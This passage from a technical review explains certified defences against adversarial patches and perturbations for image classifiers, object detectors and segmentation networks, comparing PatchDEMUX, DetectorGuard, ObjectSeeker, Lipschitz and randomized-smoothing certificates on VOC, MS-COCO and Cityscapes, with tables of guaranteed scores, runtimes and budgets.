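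1. It applies each mask in turn. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds every other mask to it. If all of these double-masked images give the same answer as the first mask, it returns that answer. If no mask passes this check, it returns the majority answer.

The certificate requires the network to be right on the clean photograph under every possible pair of masks. If the first mask hides the patch, the masked attacked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the network's answer is right whatever the second mask is. If the first mask leaves the patch visible and the network's answer is wrong, the second round rejects that answer, because one of the added masks hides the patch and restores the right answer.

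Jacob and colleagues also used the fact that one patch can't be in two places at once. Suppose that "dog" and "bicycle" are vulnerable only to a patch in the bottom left corner, and "person" only to one near the top. None of the three labels can be certified individually, but at least one will still be predicted correctly under any single patch.

The next table gives average precision in per cent, calculated from a precision-recall curve that pools all classes and starts at 25% recall, so it is not the usual VOC mAP. The last column is for a network that was also trained on masked images.

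| Setting | VOC 2007 | MS-COCO | MS-COCO, masks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, clean images | 96.1 | 91.4 | 91.1 |
| PatchDEMUX, clean images | 92.6 | 83.8 | 85.3 |
| PatchDEMUX, guaranteed under attack | 56.0 | 38.0 | 44.9 |

Jacob and colleagues say that better results on VOC are expected because it has fewer classes than MS-COCO and is therefore easier. They compare the VOC network with the MS-COCO network in the last column, which is 11 points behind. But that MS-COCO network trained on masked images, and the VOC network did not. When neither network trains on masked images, the gap is 18 points. Object size probably contributes too, because many objects in MS-COCO are small and a mask can hide a small object completely.

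The defence lowered clean average precision on VOC by only 3.5 points, but it is slow. On MS-COCO, the median time per image rose from 0.03 seconds to 5.7 seconds. Using 16 masks instead of 36 reduced this to 1.9 seconds and lowered the scores by at most two points. The guarantee also weakens quickly as patches grow. For a patch covering 8% of the image, the guaranteed score on MS-COCO was 19.7%.

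### Guarantees for object detectors

Jacob and colleagues note that certified robustness is harder to define for detection and segmentation. A detector outputs a list of boxes of no fixed length, so there is no single answer to keep constant. Xiang, Mittal and co-workers therefore designed DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker to cover only patches that hide an object from the detector, and tested both defences on VOC and MS-COCO.

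DetectorGuard runs a separate, patch-resistant classifier over small windows of the image and compares its output with the detector's boxes. If the classifier finds signs of an object where the detector has no box, the system raises an alarm. For a certified object, a patch can't remove the box without triggering this alarm.

ObjectSeeker is designed to recover the object instead. It draws lines across the image at many positions and blanks out each side of every line in turn. If a line misses the patch, one of the two resulting images is free of the patch, and the detector can find the object there if enough of the object is visible. The method doesn't require knowing the patch's size in advance. Neither defence's guarantee covers false boxes.

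### Faster certificates for segmentation

Massena and colleagues (December 2025) compute certificates without noisy copies. They limit the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, which LipSSD did not do. If the constant is L, a perturbation of length ε can change the output, taken over all pixels together, by at most L · ε.

For each correct pixel, the method divides the gap between its two highest class scores by √2 · L. This gives a radius R_i, the smallest perturbation that could make pixel i wrong. Making several pixels wrong requires

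R₁² + R₂² + … ≤ ε²

so the method sorts the pixels by radius and counts how many fit, starting with the weakest. If ten pixels each have a radius of 0.05 and the budget is 0.1, the attacker could flip any one of them but no more than four together.

Massena and colleagues tested this on Cityscapes, Oxford-IIIT Pet and Kvasir-SEG (medical images of polyps), but not on VOC. The table gives the guaranteed pixel accuracy on Cityscapes at 1024×1024 pixels. SegCertify ran on a different, unconstrained network, and pixels without an answer count as wrong.

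| Method | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.17 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz certificate | 81.8% | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| SegCertify, 60 noisy copies | 53.5% | 38.9% | about 60 s |
| SegCertify, 80 or 120 noisy copies | 83.1% | 84.8% | about 63 s |

With enough noisy copies, smoothing gave the better guarantee but took about 600 times as long. On the polyp images, the Lipschitz certificate was weak even at a budget of 0.1, where it could not rule out the network missing 61% of the polyp pixels.

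A smoothing method that researchers did test on VOC 2012 is even slower. The method in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) adds less noise near the pixels it is classifying and more noise further away. It also uses the fact that one perturbation has to attack all the pixels at once. On 100 validation images, its certificates reached a radius of 1.15. It outperformed SegCertify among models the paper calls high-accuracy, meaning those with an mIoU above 35.3%, whereas ordinary networks on VOC exceed 75%. Massena and colleagues report that the method used 153,600 noisy copies and took 20 minutes per image on Cityscapes.

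Hashemi and colleagues avoid dividing the risk among pixels by giving a guarantee that covers a stated share of the perturbations drawn at random from a chosen distribution. An attacker does not draw at random, though, and may look for exactly the perturbations outside that share. Their experiments used street scenes and medical images.

### Certified budgets compared with 8/255

All these Euclidean budgets are far smaller than those in the attack experiments. A perturbation that changes each of d colour values by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of (8/255) · √d, which is 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image and 23.5 for a 500×375 photograph. The next table converts the certified budgets into an equal change to every colour value. The VOC rows assume a full-size photograph, so they are approximate where the network received a resized one.

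| Test or certificate | Image size | Euclidean length | Even change, in steps of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual attack, CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 1.74 | 8 |
| Usual attack, VOC | 500×375 | 23.5 | 8 |
| Localised smoothing, VOC | 500×375 | 1.15 | 0.39 |
| MultiGuard, VOC | 500×375 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Lipschitz certificate, Cityscapes | 1024×1024 | 0.1 | 0.014 |

Measured by Euclidean length, MultiGuard's radius of 0.5 is 29% of the usual attack budget on CIFAR-10 but only 2% on VOC. It would cover changing 254 of the photograph's 562,500 colour values by 8/255, but not changing all of them. The certificate also covers some changes that exceed the 8/255 limit, such as changing one colour value by half its range. PatchDEMUX cannot be compared on this scale, because a patch can change the image by a Euclidean length above 100, while faint noise over the whole image is outside PatchDEMUX's guarantee.

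More noise can't close the gap. Even if the network made the same prediction for all 1,000 noisy copies, a radius of 23.5 would require σ = 9.6, a standard deviation nearly ten times the range from black to white. With a million copies, σ would still have to be about 5.4. Image size matters most for certified defences here, because the Euclidean length of an 8/255 perturbation grows with √d, as does the vulnerability of an untrained network, while the radius that smoothing can prove depends only on σ and the votes.

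Within its budget, though, a certificate holds against every attack, including future ones. A score under attack can only overestimate robustness, as DDC-AT's did, whereas any error in a certificate is an underestimate. Massena and colleagues ran three segmentation attacks on one of their certified networks, and the pixel accuracy stayed above the guaranteed value at every budget. The gap widened as the budget grew, partly because the proof allows for output changes that no real perturbation could cause. The attacks may also have missed the worst perturbations.
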